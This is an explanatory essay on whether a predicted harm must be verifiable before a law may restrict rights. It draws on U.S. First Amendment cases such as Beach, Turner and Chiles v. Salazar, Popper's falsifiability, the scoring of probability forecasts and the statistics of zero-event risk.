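# Must a predicted harm be verifiable before law restricts rights?

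## What the question is and the legal terms it needs

In constitutional law, a predictive harm is one that has not yet occurred when a legislature passes a law to prevent it. A present harm is already occurring at that point and is documented in the record. Laws against either kind of harm may restrict a constitutional right, but a court reviewing a law against a predictive harm can examine only a forecast of the injury.

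Benjamin's *Proactive legislation and the First Amendment* compares two laws that the U.S. Congress passed in the 1990s, one of each kind. Minors could already reach pornography online when Congress enacted the Communications Decency Act. Congress also required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, the rule at issue in the *Turner Broadcasting* litigation, to prevent a harm to broadcasters that, on Benjamin's account, had not yet happened. The distinction is not always this clear. Senator James Exon, who sponsored the Decency Act, defended it mainly by predicting what the internet would become, at a time when few homes had internet access.

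If the law acts early, a small intervention may have a large effect, because no industry has settled into habits that the law must undo. The drawback, as Benjamin points out, is that nobody can know afterwards whether the harm would have happened.

This raises three further questions. Can anyone test the forecast? If doubt remains, should the risk of error fall on the people whose right the law restricts or on the people the harm would affect? And does the answer depend on which right is restricted? For example, a forecast might be strong enough to justify limiting what a company pumps out of the ground but too weak to justify limiting what it publishes. American courts have worked on these questions longest in cases about the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press in the U.S. Constitution. The same questions now arise over laws against catastrophic risks from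 artificial intelligence, where lawyers also dispute whether the regulated activity is speech.

### Laws that need no evidence

American courts can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the Constitution, but they examine some statutes more closely than others. They use a small set of tests, called levels of scrutiny, and the level a court applies largely determines who has to prove what.

The most lenient standard is rational-basis review, which covers ordinary economic and social legislation. The U.S. Supreme Court stated it starkly in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). A 1984 statute required cable television systems to obtain a franchise from local government, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and used no public right-of-way. Some companies ran wires from a satellite dish on one roof to neighboring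 buildings, and they needed a franchise only if the buildings had different owners. The companies called this distinction arbitrary.

A federal appeals court could not think of a reason for the distinction either, and told the Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge, to supply facts to justify it. The Commission answered that it knew of no policy reasons beyond those one of the judges had already suggested. The court dismissed that judge's rationale as "a naked intuition" and held the distinction unconstitutional.

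The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Thomas wrote that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." The government did not have to produce a record, or even show that Congress had acted for the reason the government's lawyers gave. The challengers had to disprove every conceivable reason for the choice. And because Congress has to draw a line somewhere when it decides whom to regulate, the exact position of the line is "virtually unreviewable."

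One of the reasons the Court conceived was a forecast. Suppose several companies want to serve a city block of separately owned buildings. The first to install a dish can connect the building next door for the price of a few feet of cable, while a rival has to buy its own dish. The first company could then charge well above its costs and still undercut everyone else. Nobody had shown that this had happened anywhere. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that the theory assumed a great deal about "what is essentially a hypothetical market" and overlooked competition from traditional cable. He also thought that almost any law could pass such a test, which made it "tantamount to no review at all." The majority conceded that its assumptions about the market might be wrong, but said it was enough that they were arguable.

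Lower courts still apply the test. The legal database vLex lists 2,411 later cases that cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, including federal rulings from 2020 and 2021 that put the same burden on challengers. So for most legislation, a predicted harm does not have to be verifiable. To use an example from Benjamin, a legislature may restrict sugar imports before any farmer has lost a sale, and no court will ask to see its projections.

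The U.S. Supreme Court defended this leniency by arguing that judges need not correct foolish laws because voters eventually will. That argument is weaker when a law restricts speech, because speech is one way voters learn that a law is foolish. The satellite companies also raised a First Amendment claim, which the Court left for the lower courts. A year later, in *Turner*, which involved the same industry, the Court held that cable operators engage in speech and that the government, rather than the challengers, had the burden of justifying the carriage rule.

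### When the government must prove its case

Heightened scrutiny is the common name for two tests, intermediate and strict scrutiny, under which the government must justify a law that burdens a right. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview written for members of Congress, a law survives either test only if the government proves that its reason for restricting speech is important enough, that the law directly serves that purpose, and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning it does not restrict much more speech than the purpose calls for.

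Which strength applies depends mostly on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law singles out speech by its subject, message or the opinion it expresses. A content-neutral law burdens speech without regard to any of these. A ban on posting any signs on public property is neutral, and so is a state fair's rule that everyone who sells or solicits must do it at a designated spot. The *Turner* opinion, which Open Casebook's *The Distinction Between Content-Based vs. Content-Neutral Laws* reprints in edited form, explains that the two are treated differently because a government that regulates by message may be using a legitimate goal as a pretext for suppressing unpopular ideas. Neutral laws usually carry less of that danger.

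Content-based laws, which restrict speech because of what it says, generally face strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, such as national security or the well-being of minors, and that no less restrictive means would serve that interest. SCOTUSblog reports that the Supreme Court, in its most recent major statement of the rule, repeated that it is "rare" for a regulation to survive this test.

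Intermediate scrutiny applies to most content-neutral laws and to most restrictions on commercial advertising. The government needs only an important or substantial interest, and it need not choose the least restrictive means as long as the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A city that limits the volume of music at a park bandshell has to meet this standard. The standard is still much stricter than the one in *Beach*, because the city has to supply the justification itself.

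Under either test, the government can lose solely because it has not shown a real threat of harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that laws more often fail for poor tailoring, but that courts also reject them when the government cannot show its concerns to be "real" and "not merely conjectural." A law can fail this way even if the interest it protects is important in the abstract, when there is no evidence that anything concrete threatens that interest. For preventive restrictions on speech, the government must demonstrate that the problem is serious and that the restriction will materially help to solve it. A danger can be real before anyone has been hurt, so these requirements do not quite amount to a rule that the harm must already have happened. Much of the later argument concerns how a government could show that such a danger is real.

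A Supreme Court ruling in March 2026 shows how much depends on which test a court applies. Colorado had prohibited licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" on minors, a term that covers any attempt to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. Two lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they applied rational-basis review and refused to block it. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. It held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech based on viewpoint, because a counselor could support a client's gender transition but could not help a client who wanted the opposite change. It also held that the lower courts should have applied a far more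 demanding test. Colorado's evidence about the therapy's harm had not changed, but the state could no longer win merely by showing that its law was rational.

Colorado had also compared its law to malpractice suits, which have long penalized professionals for what they tell their clients. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a malpractice claimant must prove an actual injury and trace it to the professional's breach of duty. Colorado's law threatened fines and the loss of a license for expressing a view, whether or not the client was harmed. A critical commentary, the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar*, calls this the first use of the First Amendment to apply strict scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy, and argues that the damage extends well beyond this one practice. The case shows that a court may partly decide a dispute over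 a predicted or suspected harm before it examines the evidence, when it classifies the regulated activity as speech or conduct.

Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are legal bars on expression imposed before publication. The classic form is licensing, which the English government used in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries to control what could be printed, who could print it and who could sell it. The Congressional Research Service describes that system as the abuse the First Amendment was aimed at. A court order against publishing something is also a prior restraint. Courts apply a "heavy presumption" that a prior restraint is invalid, which the government can overcome only by meeting its burden of justification. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing a classified study. Where officials screen speech by content, courts may also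 require them to go before a judge promptly and prove that the restraint is lawful. Licensing a business or profession for health and safety does not always raise the same fear of censorship.

Prior restraint is a rule about when the government steps in, whatever the harm. In practice it directly concerns predicted harm, because any harm from a publication can only be predicted before it is published.

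### An older dispute about the same thing

Long before the levels of scrutiny existed, lawyers argued over harms that might never occur when they debated the police power, the general authority of the American states to regulate for health, safety, morals and welfare. *The Evolving Police Power* (Reynolds and Kopel 2000) contrasts two treatise writers. In 1886 Christopher Tiedeman held that the state may stop people from using what is theirs to injure others, and that a law which goes further is a "usurpation." By 1904 Ernst Freund described the power as one for "the prevention and anticipation of wrong." In Freund's view, careful people must accept limits on their liberty because careless or unscrupulous people might abuse the same liberty. This position largely prevailed, but Freund did not think that legislatures should judge their own forecasts. Freund warned that the power would be practically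 unlimited if passing a statute were conclusive evidence that the danger existed. *Beach* comes close to what Freund warned against. Reynolds and Kopel also see the older view returning in some state courts. A Tennessee court, for example, struck down a law on grandparents' visiting rights because the state may not overrule parents without a significant risk of substantial harm to the child. But that test still lets the state act on a risk, which Tiedeman's principle of direct injury does not readily allow.

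### Future, uncertain and unprovable

People who object to laws against predicted harms tend to call the harms speculative. The word can mean that a harm lies in the future, that it is uncertain, or that nobody could ever prove it, and these are separate objections.

We can't tell how likely a harm is just from the fact that it is in the future. If a town draws water from a reservoir faster than rain refills it, a future shortage is close to certain.

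A harm can be uncertain even if it is happening now, because uncertainty depends on the evidence. Colorado told the Supreme Court that there was mounting evidence that conversion therapy is associated with depression and suicide attempts. If the therapy causes these harms, it was causing them before the state legislated. An association doesn't establish that the therapy causes them, but better studies could reduce that uncertainty without waiting for future events.

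An unprovable harm is one that no available observation would confirm. Reynolds and Kopel quote an example from Freund that illustrates this, although he used it to make a different point. A legislature that bans cremation might say that cremation offends good morals, and it is hard to think what anyone could observe to confirm that harm. If the legislature said instead that cremation helps murderers destroy evidence, an investigator could at least look for cases. Freund doubted that courts would accept the moral ground, and thought they might find a total ban excessive as a way to preserve evidence.

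The cable carriage rule shows how the properties can combine. In 1992 the harm to broadcasters was future and uncertain but provable, because Congress could have waited and counted the stations that cable companies dropped and the stations that then closed. Benjamin calls such harms "predictive but provable." He would have courts presume against laws that burden speech to prevent them, unless the harm is likely to be substantial and irreparable. This differs from objecting that a harm is conjectural, because it applies even when a legislature has good evidence for its forecast but could have waited to see. Once the legislature acts, that opportunity is largely gone. After Congress ordered the cable companies to carry local stations, nobody could observe what they would have done otherwise, and any later evidence on the point had to be indirect.

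## Which forecasts can be tested and which cannot

Congress could have tested its forecast about cable television by waiting, but many forecasts that legislators hear are harder to check. A warning that a drug "will ruin a generation" has no date and no measure of ruin. An engineer's estimate that a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding this year has a time limit and a clearly defined event, but a year without an explosion would not show whether the true figure was one in a million or one in a thousand.

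### What the wording of a forecast allows

The best-known account of testing comes from the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994), who proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this view to a contrast that impressed him as a young man in Vienna, between Albert Einstein's theory of relativity and the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Relativity implied that solid bodies deflect light, which was improbable by the physics of the day, and the theory would have failed if astronomers had found otherwise in 1919. Popper could not imagine any human behavior that would have counted against the psychoanalytic theories. He thought their apparent strength, the ability to explain everything, meant that they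 predicted nothing.

Some philosophers of the time instead asked whether a statement is verifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one of Popper's objections was that this test counts "unicorns exist" as a scientific claim. Finding one unicorn would verify the claim, but no search could refute it, because there might be a unicorn somewhere nobody has looked. A law of nature can be refuted but not verified. For example, the conservation of energy implies that there is no perpetual motion machine. A single working machine would refute the law, but verifying it would require inspecting every machine that will ever exist, which nobody can do.

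If a company says that no dam of its design will ever fail, a single collapse would refute the claim, but no number of years without a collapse would prove it. If a critic says that a dam of this design will fail some day, a collapse would prove the critic right, but waiting could never refute the forecast, because a dam could still fail later. If the critic says that one will fail before 2030, the forecast can be proved or refuted, because it is true if a dam collapses before then and false if every such dam is still standing when 2030 begins.

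A deadline can turn an irrefutable forecast into a refutable one. Popper made the same point about coins. Nobody can refute the claim that heads will turn up eventually, because the next toss could always be heads, but a few tosses can refute the claim that every head is immediately followed by tails.

A deadline does not help much if nobody has settled what counts as the event. Popper, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand." His example was Marxism, which he thought had begun as a genuinely predictive theory and stopped being one when its followers adjusted it to fit each failed prediction. A forecaster does the same thing on a smaller scale by predicting "serious shortages by 2030" and then explaining in 2030 that the phrase meant a rise in prices. Even a precise forecast needs somebody to decide whether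 the event took place. Popper compared scientists accepting an observation to a jury reaching a verdict, since both decide by agreement, under rules, and can be wrong.

A forecaster can also make a vague claim testable by attaching it to a theory. Popper's example was element 72, now called hafnium. According to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties, so that chemists knew what to look for. An investigator told only that a pesticide will one day cause a disaster has nothing to look for, but if the forecaster adds that the pesticide kills the insects that pollinate a particular crop, the investigator can count those insects this summer.

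### Forecasts that state a probability

Careful forecasters usually give an event a probability, and Popper recognized that probability statements posed a serious difficulty for his view. A hundred heads in a row is extremely improbable with a fair coin but still possible, so it does not strictly contradict the claim that the coin is fair. He concluded that, as a matter of logic, probability statements can be neither falsified nor verified. Physicists still reject them routinely. He argued that they do so by following a practical rule of refusing to treat a result as a huge coincidence if they can reproduce it at will.

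Testing a probability forecast requires repeated cases, which legislatures often don't have. If an economist tells a committee that the banking system has a 10% chance of collapsing in the next decade, there will be only one such decade to check. The economist can say the forecast was sound whether or not the system collapses.

A single outcome can still favor one forecaster over another. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the event happens, the evidence favors the 10% forecaster by 0.10 to 0.01, or 10 to 1. Someone who had given each forecaster a 50% chance of being right should now be about 91% confident in the 10% forecaster. If the event does not happen, the evidence favors the 1% forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.90, and the same person should be about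 52% confident in that forecaster.

If a predicted disaster does not happen, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance, favoring one who gave it 1% by about 20 to 1. It is very weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance. When comparing the 10% and 1% forecasts, it would take about 24 independent cases without a disaster to offset one with a disaster.

When forecasters make many predictions, others can score their accuracy. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common method in 1950. The scorer counts an event as 1 and its absence as 0, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the result, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not, while one who says 1% scores about 0.98 and 0.0001. The method is useful because forecasters get their best average score by stating the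 probability they believe. If the true chance is 10%, someone who keeps saying 10% will average 0.090 and someone who keeps saying 1% will average 0.098. That gap is small, and it takes many forecasts to detect reliably.

A scorer can also check calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. This works well for rain but less well for the unprecedented harms that preventive laws often address. Even if a forecaster has an excellent record on elections and oil prices, a legislature still has to judge whether that skill carries over to something that has never happened.

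### Why a clean record proves so little

A clean record, which people often offer as proof of safety, only sets an upper limit on the likely risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons how to calculate that limit when some were reporting series of endoscopic operations without a single death. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon with 150 trouble-free operations can therefore rule out a complication rate above 2% at that level of confidence, but not a rate of 1%.

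If each trial has probability p of producing the event, the chance of n trials in a row without it is (1 − p)^n. An analyst who will tolerate a 5% chance of a misleadingly clean record sets this equal to 0.05. When p is small, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Regulators often worry about risks much smaller than a surgeon's. To show that the yearly chance of disaster at one type of plant is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 plant-years without a disaster, which is one plant running for 30,000 years or 300 similar plants running for a century.

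Even this assumes that the trials are independent, a condition Winkler, Smith and Fryback include when they state the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The assumption often fails for technology. If 300 plants run the same control software, a flaw that stays hidden in one will probably stay hidden in all of them until conditions change, and then it may appear everywhere at once. An engineer might learn little more from a year of operating all 300 than from a year of operating one.

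The rule can also overstate a risk, because 3/n is the highest risk the record allows, not an estimate of the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the overstatement grows when analysts combine several risks. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which has run 3,000 times without failing. The rule gives each part a maximum risk of 1 in 1,000, and adding these gives about 1 in 100 for the machine. But if every part failed that often, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the ten would be about 1 in 10 trillion. A legislature that adds up worst cases in this way can be alarmed by a risk figure that its own evidence contradicts.

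### Questions that science can pose but not answer

In his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state in the language of science but that science cannot answer.

His main example was low-level radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for certain groups, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

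The numbers are so large because the sample an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as big takes about four times as many animals. Weinberg considered raising the dose about thirtyfold, to approximate what a woman might receive over her childbearing years, but the experiment would still have needed some 10 million mice, and its results would still have had to be extrapolated to people. Indirect experiments suggested that at low doses the effect might follow the square of the dose, which would make it much smaller, but that conclusion was itself an extrapolation. Even if the full experiment had found nothing, it would only have shown that any effect was probably below some size, because no finite experiment can prove that something is completely harmless.

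Weinberg gave catastrophic reactor accidents as another example. Engineers estimated their probability by drawing a tree of possible failures and multiplying the known failure rates of the components along each branch. The result was about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted it, partly because nobody could prove that the tree included every way a reactor might fail. Nobody could check the estimate directly either, because that would mean something like building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even if no accident occurred in those 10 million reactor-years, the 3/n rule would only put the risk below 3 in 10 million, which is not enough to confirm the estimate.

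A single dispute can include both kinds of question. Weinberg regarded it as settled science that a boiling water reactor would suffer a catastrophe if every safety rod failed just as the turbine tripped and no other protection had been installed. Whether all the rods could ever fail at once was a trans-scientific question, and experts with sound credentials disagreed about it.

He also thought much of social science was trans-scientific for a different reason. People vary and are conscious of what they do, so researchers can predict the average behavior of large groups much better than a particular decision or a unique event. This matters for legislation because many predicted harms depend on people's choices. The forecast about broadcasters, for instance, was largely a forecast of what cable executives would decide.

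Weinberg wanted scientists to answer whatever they could about trans-scientific dangers and to be honest about where their knowledge stopped, which neither side had done in the quarrel over low-level radiation. The rest would be left to hearings, where opposing experts face questions, and to ordinary politics. He admitted that public debate can make unlikely accidents seem more likely than they are, but on balance he favored it, and he thought the heavier emphasis on safety in American reactors, compared with Soviet ones, was an advantage.

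### Harms that leave no evidence

With enough money and time, somebody could in principle run the tests that require so many mice or reactor-years. Prevention creates a different problem, as it did with the cable rule, because a law that works removes the evidence that it was needed.

Suppose a state bans a pesticide because its legislature expects the pesticide to wipe out a fishery within ten years. Ten years later, the fish are thriving. Supporters credit the ban, opponents say the fish were never in danger, and the fish's survival is equally good evidence for both claims. If the fish die out despite the ban, the question is still unsettled, because residue already in the river or something else may have killed them. A public warning can make the forecast untestable in the same way, even without a law, if it leads farmers to switch to another product.

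Investigators can sometimes work around this problem. Biologists can expose fish to the pesticide in tanks or, if a neighboring state still allows it, compare the two states' rivers. Such comparisons make local laws easier to evaluate than universal ones, and harms that stay in one place easier to study than harms that spread. When a law applies everywhere, or a disaster in one place would reach everyone, there is no unaffected place to use for comparison.

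The most extreme case is an event that leaves nobody to record it. The forecast "Humanity will be extinct by 2100" has a clear meaning and a deadline. People could refute it by being alive in 2100, but nobody could ever confirm it. This distorts the scoring of forecasts. Suppose one person gives extinction a probability of 10% and another gives it 1%. Extinction would favor the 10% forecast by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to score it. Every result that anyone can observe favors the lower number, whichever forecast is right.

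The historical record has a similar bias. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and if each year counts as a trial, the 3/n rule would put the yearly risk of extinction from long-standing natural hazards below about 1 in 100,000. But only a species that has survived can do this calculation, so it will find no extinction in its past even if it survived by luck. Philosophers disagree about how much to discount the record for this bias. The record also tells us nothing about the risk from hazards that did not exist until recently.

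### Falsifiability in American courts

The U.S. Supreme Court brought some of Popper's vocabulary into American law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with serious birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and reported that none of them found that the drug could cause malformations in humans. The families offered eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of the published data. The lower courts refused to consider their testimony because scientists did not generally accept their methods.

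In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced the general-acceptance test. A trial judge must decide whether an expert's testimony is relevant and rests on a reliable foundation. Justice Blackmun, citing Popper, wrote that a key question would ordinarily be whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been. Judges may also consider peer review, the method's error rate and its acceptance in the field, but no single factor is decisive. *Daubert* still governs expert testimony in federal courts. A 2023 amendment to the rule on experts stressed that the side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets the requirements.

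Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that the old test was gone but objected to the general advice that followed. He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by the claim that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, and he suspected that some trial judges would be too. He did not think the rules gave judges the authority to become "amateur scientists."

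He had a point about the term, because many false theories are falsifiable. The claim that the moon is made of cheese, for example, is falsifiable but not reliable. People have reason to rely on a theory when it has survived serious attempts to refute it, which is why the second half of Blackmun's question, whether anyone has tested the theory, matters so much. Popper would not have called even a well-tested theory proved. *Conjectures and exhumations*, an article on how federal courts cite the philosophy of science, describes what entered American law as "a version of" his philosophy.

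*Daubert* interprets the rules of evidence, which govern what a judge or jury may hear at trial, so it does not bind legislatures. A witness can give a legislative committee a forecast that nobody could ever test, and the committee can write a statute based on it. If someone later challenges the statute and the government calls the same witness at a federal trial, the judge must apply *Daubert* to the testimony. But under rational-basis review, as *Beach* showed, the government does not need to call any witnesses.

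### Do untestable reasons enlarge the state?

The economist and lawyer J. Gregory Sidak thinks courts should ask more of legislatures than this. *Mr. Justice Nemo's Social Statics* (2001) begins with an unnamed Supreme Court justice who told him that the collapse of communism had made no difference to the Court's work, since the Constitution could accommodate socialism as easily as democratic capitalism. Sidak thought this was like ignoring the result of an experiment. He contrasts two views of what makes a law legitimate. The first is that someone with authority commanded it. The second, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that long experience has shown it to work better than the known alternatives.

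Sidak's main target is constitutional doctrine. He argues that judges and law professors favor theories that no fact could contradict, such as Bruce Ackerman's theory that Americans informally amended the Constitution during the New Deal, in a "constitutional moment." Sidak asks how anyone could show that such a moment had or had not occurred. If the test were public enthusiasm, the 1991 Gulf War might qualify. Because evidence can't refute a rationale like this, the people who use it have more discretion. Sidak concludes that nonfalsifiable rationales tend to increase the size of the state, and with it the power and prestige of the courts and the legal academy.

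His argument also applies to forecasts, although he was not writing about them in particular. If a legislature may restrict something because it will lead to disaster "some day," that reason never expires, and the legislature can reuse it to justify further restrictions.

Sidak proposes treating a statute as a hypothesis that its restriction on liberty or property is necessary to achieve its purpose. Evidence could refute the hypothesis but never prove it, and a court would strike down a law whose premises were demonstrably false. Unlike heightened scrutiny, this test would apply to every law, whatever right it affected. A new discovery could invalidate a statute that was valid when it passed. Sidak accepts that governing would become harder, and he compares this to the rule that the government must pay for property it takes, which he thinks results in fewer but better interventions. He is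 less sure whether judges can be trusted to apply the test, because they might be as likely as legislators to try, futilely, to steer processes beyond anyone's control.

The essay supports its claim about the growth of the state with only a series of examples, not a count of laws or decisions that would test it. Untestable reasons can also support the state doing less. "The market will correct this in the long run" has no deadline either. Whether such reasons enlarge the state probably depends on who has to prove what. The proposed remedy, in which courts strike down only demonstrably false premises, would catch forecasts that evidence has refuted but not untestable ones, which can never be shown to be false. To catch those, Sidak has to rely on his additional demand that legislatures be candid about what they know and don't know.

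An untestable claim can still be true and well supported. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from non-science, not truth from falsehood, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought unscientific theories could be enlightening. For example, the claim that a large asteroid will hit the earth some day has no deadline, so no observation could refute it. Yet it is very well supported, because geologists have found the craters of earlier impacts and astronomers can see other asteroids whose orbits cross the earth's. The opposite claim, that no large asteroid will ever hit the earth, is falsifiable but almost certainly wrong.

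Great confidence in a claim that is hard to check deserves suspicion, especially when the person making the claim could have made it easier to check and chose not to. An astronomer can say how many dangerous asteroids there are and roughly how often one should hit, and other astronomers can look for mistakes. A legislature can do very little with testimony from a witness who is certain of a disaster but will not name a date, a mechanism or any finding that would change their mind.

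### Three classes of forecast

For the legal questions, it is useful to sort forecasts by what a legislature could do to check them before it acts.

Some forecasts can be tested by waiting, because we will learn whether they are true if nobody acts for a stated time. Examples are the forecast about broadcast stations and a forecast that a reservoir will run dry within five years. Benjamin calls these harms provable. A forecast that states a probability can be tested this way only if enough similar cases will occur in that time. Waiting can still be unwise. A town could test a prediction that its dam will burst by leaving the dam alone, but it would risk a flood.

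Other forecasts can be tested only through intermediate signs. Waiting for the event would take too long or cost too much, but people can check nearer consequences of the theory behind the forecast. Nobody can watch 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, but engineers can measure how often valves stick. Such evidence always leaves a gap between the sign and the event. Weinberg recounts that when small-scale experiments at Idaho Falls cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of American reactors, other experts sharply disputed the results. Forecasters can narrow the gap by saying in advance which results would count against them. Much of the dispute over forecasts of catastrophe from AI is about whether any available signs could count against those forecasts.

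The remaining forecasts are untestable in practice, because neither waiting nor any affordable study would settle them in time for the decision. Examples are the effect of 150 millirems on mice, as of 1972, and almost any prediction of disaster "some day" without a stated mechanism. A forecast can leave this class, and sometimes engineers can make the question matter less without answering it. By the time Weinberg wrote, they could build reactors that released a hundredth or less of the radiation the original standards allowed. The old limit's effect on people living nearby was still unknown, but the new releases were much closer to zero, where all scientists could agree there was no danger.

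## How American courts test a legislature's prediction

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the cable carriage rule twice, with the same statute and the same forecast each time. In 1994 the government had too little evidence to win, and in 1997 it had enough. Judges still use the standard from those two rulings when they review a legislature's predictions.

### A forecast about local television

Congress passed the "must-carry" provisions in October 1992, over a presidential veto and after three years of hearings. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the provisions required all but the smallest cable systems to carry local stations. A system with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of them for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. The operator had to keep each station at its usual channel number and generally could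 not charge it a fee. Similar provisions covered public stations.

Congress expected cable operators to drop more local stations, because operators competed with those stations for advertising and some also owned cable networks that competed for the same channels. About 60% of households with a television subscribed to cable, and most of those could not easily switch to an antenna, so a dropped station would lose them as viewers. Dropped stations would then lose advertisers, and some would cut back or close, leaving the 40% of households without cable with less to watch.

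A majority of the justices held that the rule was content-neutral, so intermediate scrutiny applied. Four of them, led by Justice Kennedy, wrote that the harm must be "real, not merely conjectural" whether a law is meant to redress past harms or to prevent anticipated ones. Benjamin criticizes this approach.

The same four justices said that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, because legislators often have to act on inferences that data cannot fully support. To reconcile this deference with the requirement that the harm be real, Kennedy wrote that judges should make sure Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence," but should not replace its forecast with their own.

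The government could not yet pass even this test. Its main evidence was a 1988 survey in which about 20% of cable systems reported having dropped or refused at least one local station. The survey did not show when this had happened or how many stations soon got their places back. Nobody had presented evidence that a station had gone bankrupt, given up its license, cut its operations or suffered a serious loss of revenue because of a cable company. The record also lacked findings on how many cable networks would lose their channels to make room for local stations. The four justices wanted to send the case back to the trial court.

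Justice Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court would have upheld the law at once, but he cast the fifth vote to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had a majority. In a separate opinion, he argued that Congress could infer the danger from the structure of the industry, even if no cable company had ever dropped a station. He also doubted that more evidence would settle much. Some of the open questions depended on what cable companies would choose to do, and because those companies were parties to the case, they might change their behavior to influence the result. Stevens thought only experience with the rule could show whether it was a mistake.

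### The second round

The trial court spent another 18 months on the facts, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997).

The evidence that cable companies would drop stations was fairly strong. A federal appeals court had struck down two earlier versions of the rule, in 1985 and 1987, so Congress could see how cable companies behaved for several years without one. The rulings had in effect forced Congress to test this part of its forecast by waiting. In the 1988 survey, 280 of the 912 stations that replied had lost or failed to get a place on at least one cable system. By the time Congress acted, according to an expert on the government's side, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, in 7,945 separate incidents. The refusals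 were therefore already a present harm by 1992, and Congress was predicting that they would multiply and ruin stations.

That second part had weaker support. Dozens of broadcasters had told Congress or the Federal Communications Commission about bankruptcies, cutbacks and lost revenue, and stations without a cable slot had trouble borrowing money. A large cable company's own study estimated that a popular station in a major market would lose $1.48 million in revenue if its cable audience fell by 5%. Yet in the years without a rule, only 31 stations went off the air, while 263 new ones started. One of the 31 closed after a tornado destroyed its transmitter.

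Kennedy answered that growth had slowed, from 4.5% in 1986 to 1.7% in 1992. Broadcasters' advertising revenue had fallen by 11% in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's had nearly doubled. He conceded that other causes, such as a recession, might explain these figures, but held that Congress was entitled to choose which explanation to accept. There was also some evidence that cable companies had held back from dropping stations to avoid provoking new regulation, in which case the harm seen in those years understated the danger.

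The U.S. Supreme Court asked only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not whether the forecast was correct. It said this standard is more lenient than the one courts apply to an administrative agency. A court can uphold a law under this standard even if the evidence conflicts. Justice Kennedy added that Congress "is under no obligation to wait until the entire harm occurs."

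The government also had to show that the rule did not burden much more speech than necessary, and the new record helped considerably. Broadcasters had gained 5,880 channels, a little over 1% of the country's roughly 500,000 cable channels. 87% of the time, cable operators met their obligations by using channels that had been unused. About 94.5% of cable systems dropped no programming, and the rest dropped an average of 1.22 services.

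O'Connor (1997), dissenting in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, agreed that Congress's predictions deserve deference but thought the majority had accepted a series of untested assumptions. One was that cable operators would drop stations people wanted to watch to win those stations' advertisers. But advertising brought in only 1% to 5% of most large operators' revenue, and dropping the stations would risk subscriptions, which brought in most of the rest. Even if a station closed, its advertisers might move to another broadcaster. O'Connor also noted that much of the testimony about cable companies' motives came from broadcasters and their allies, who were now defending the law in court. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission had found that most of the stations left off cable were distant duplicates of network stations or local ones that few people watched.

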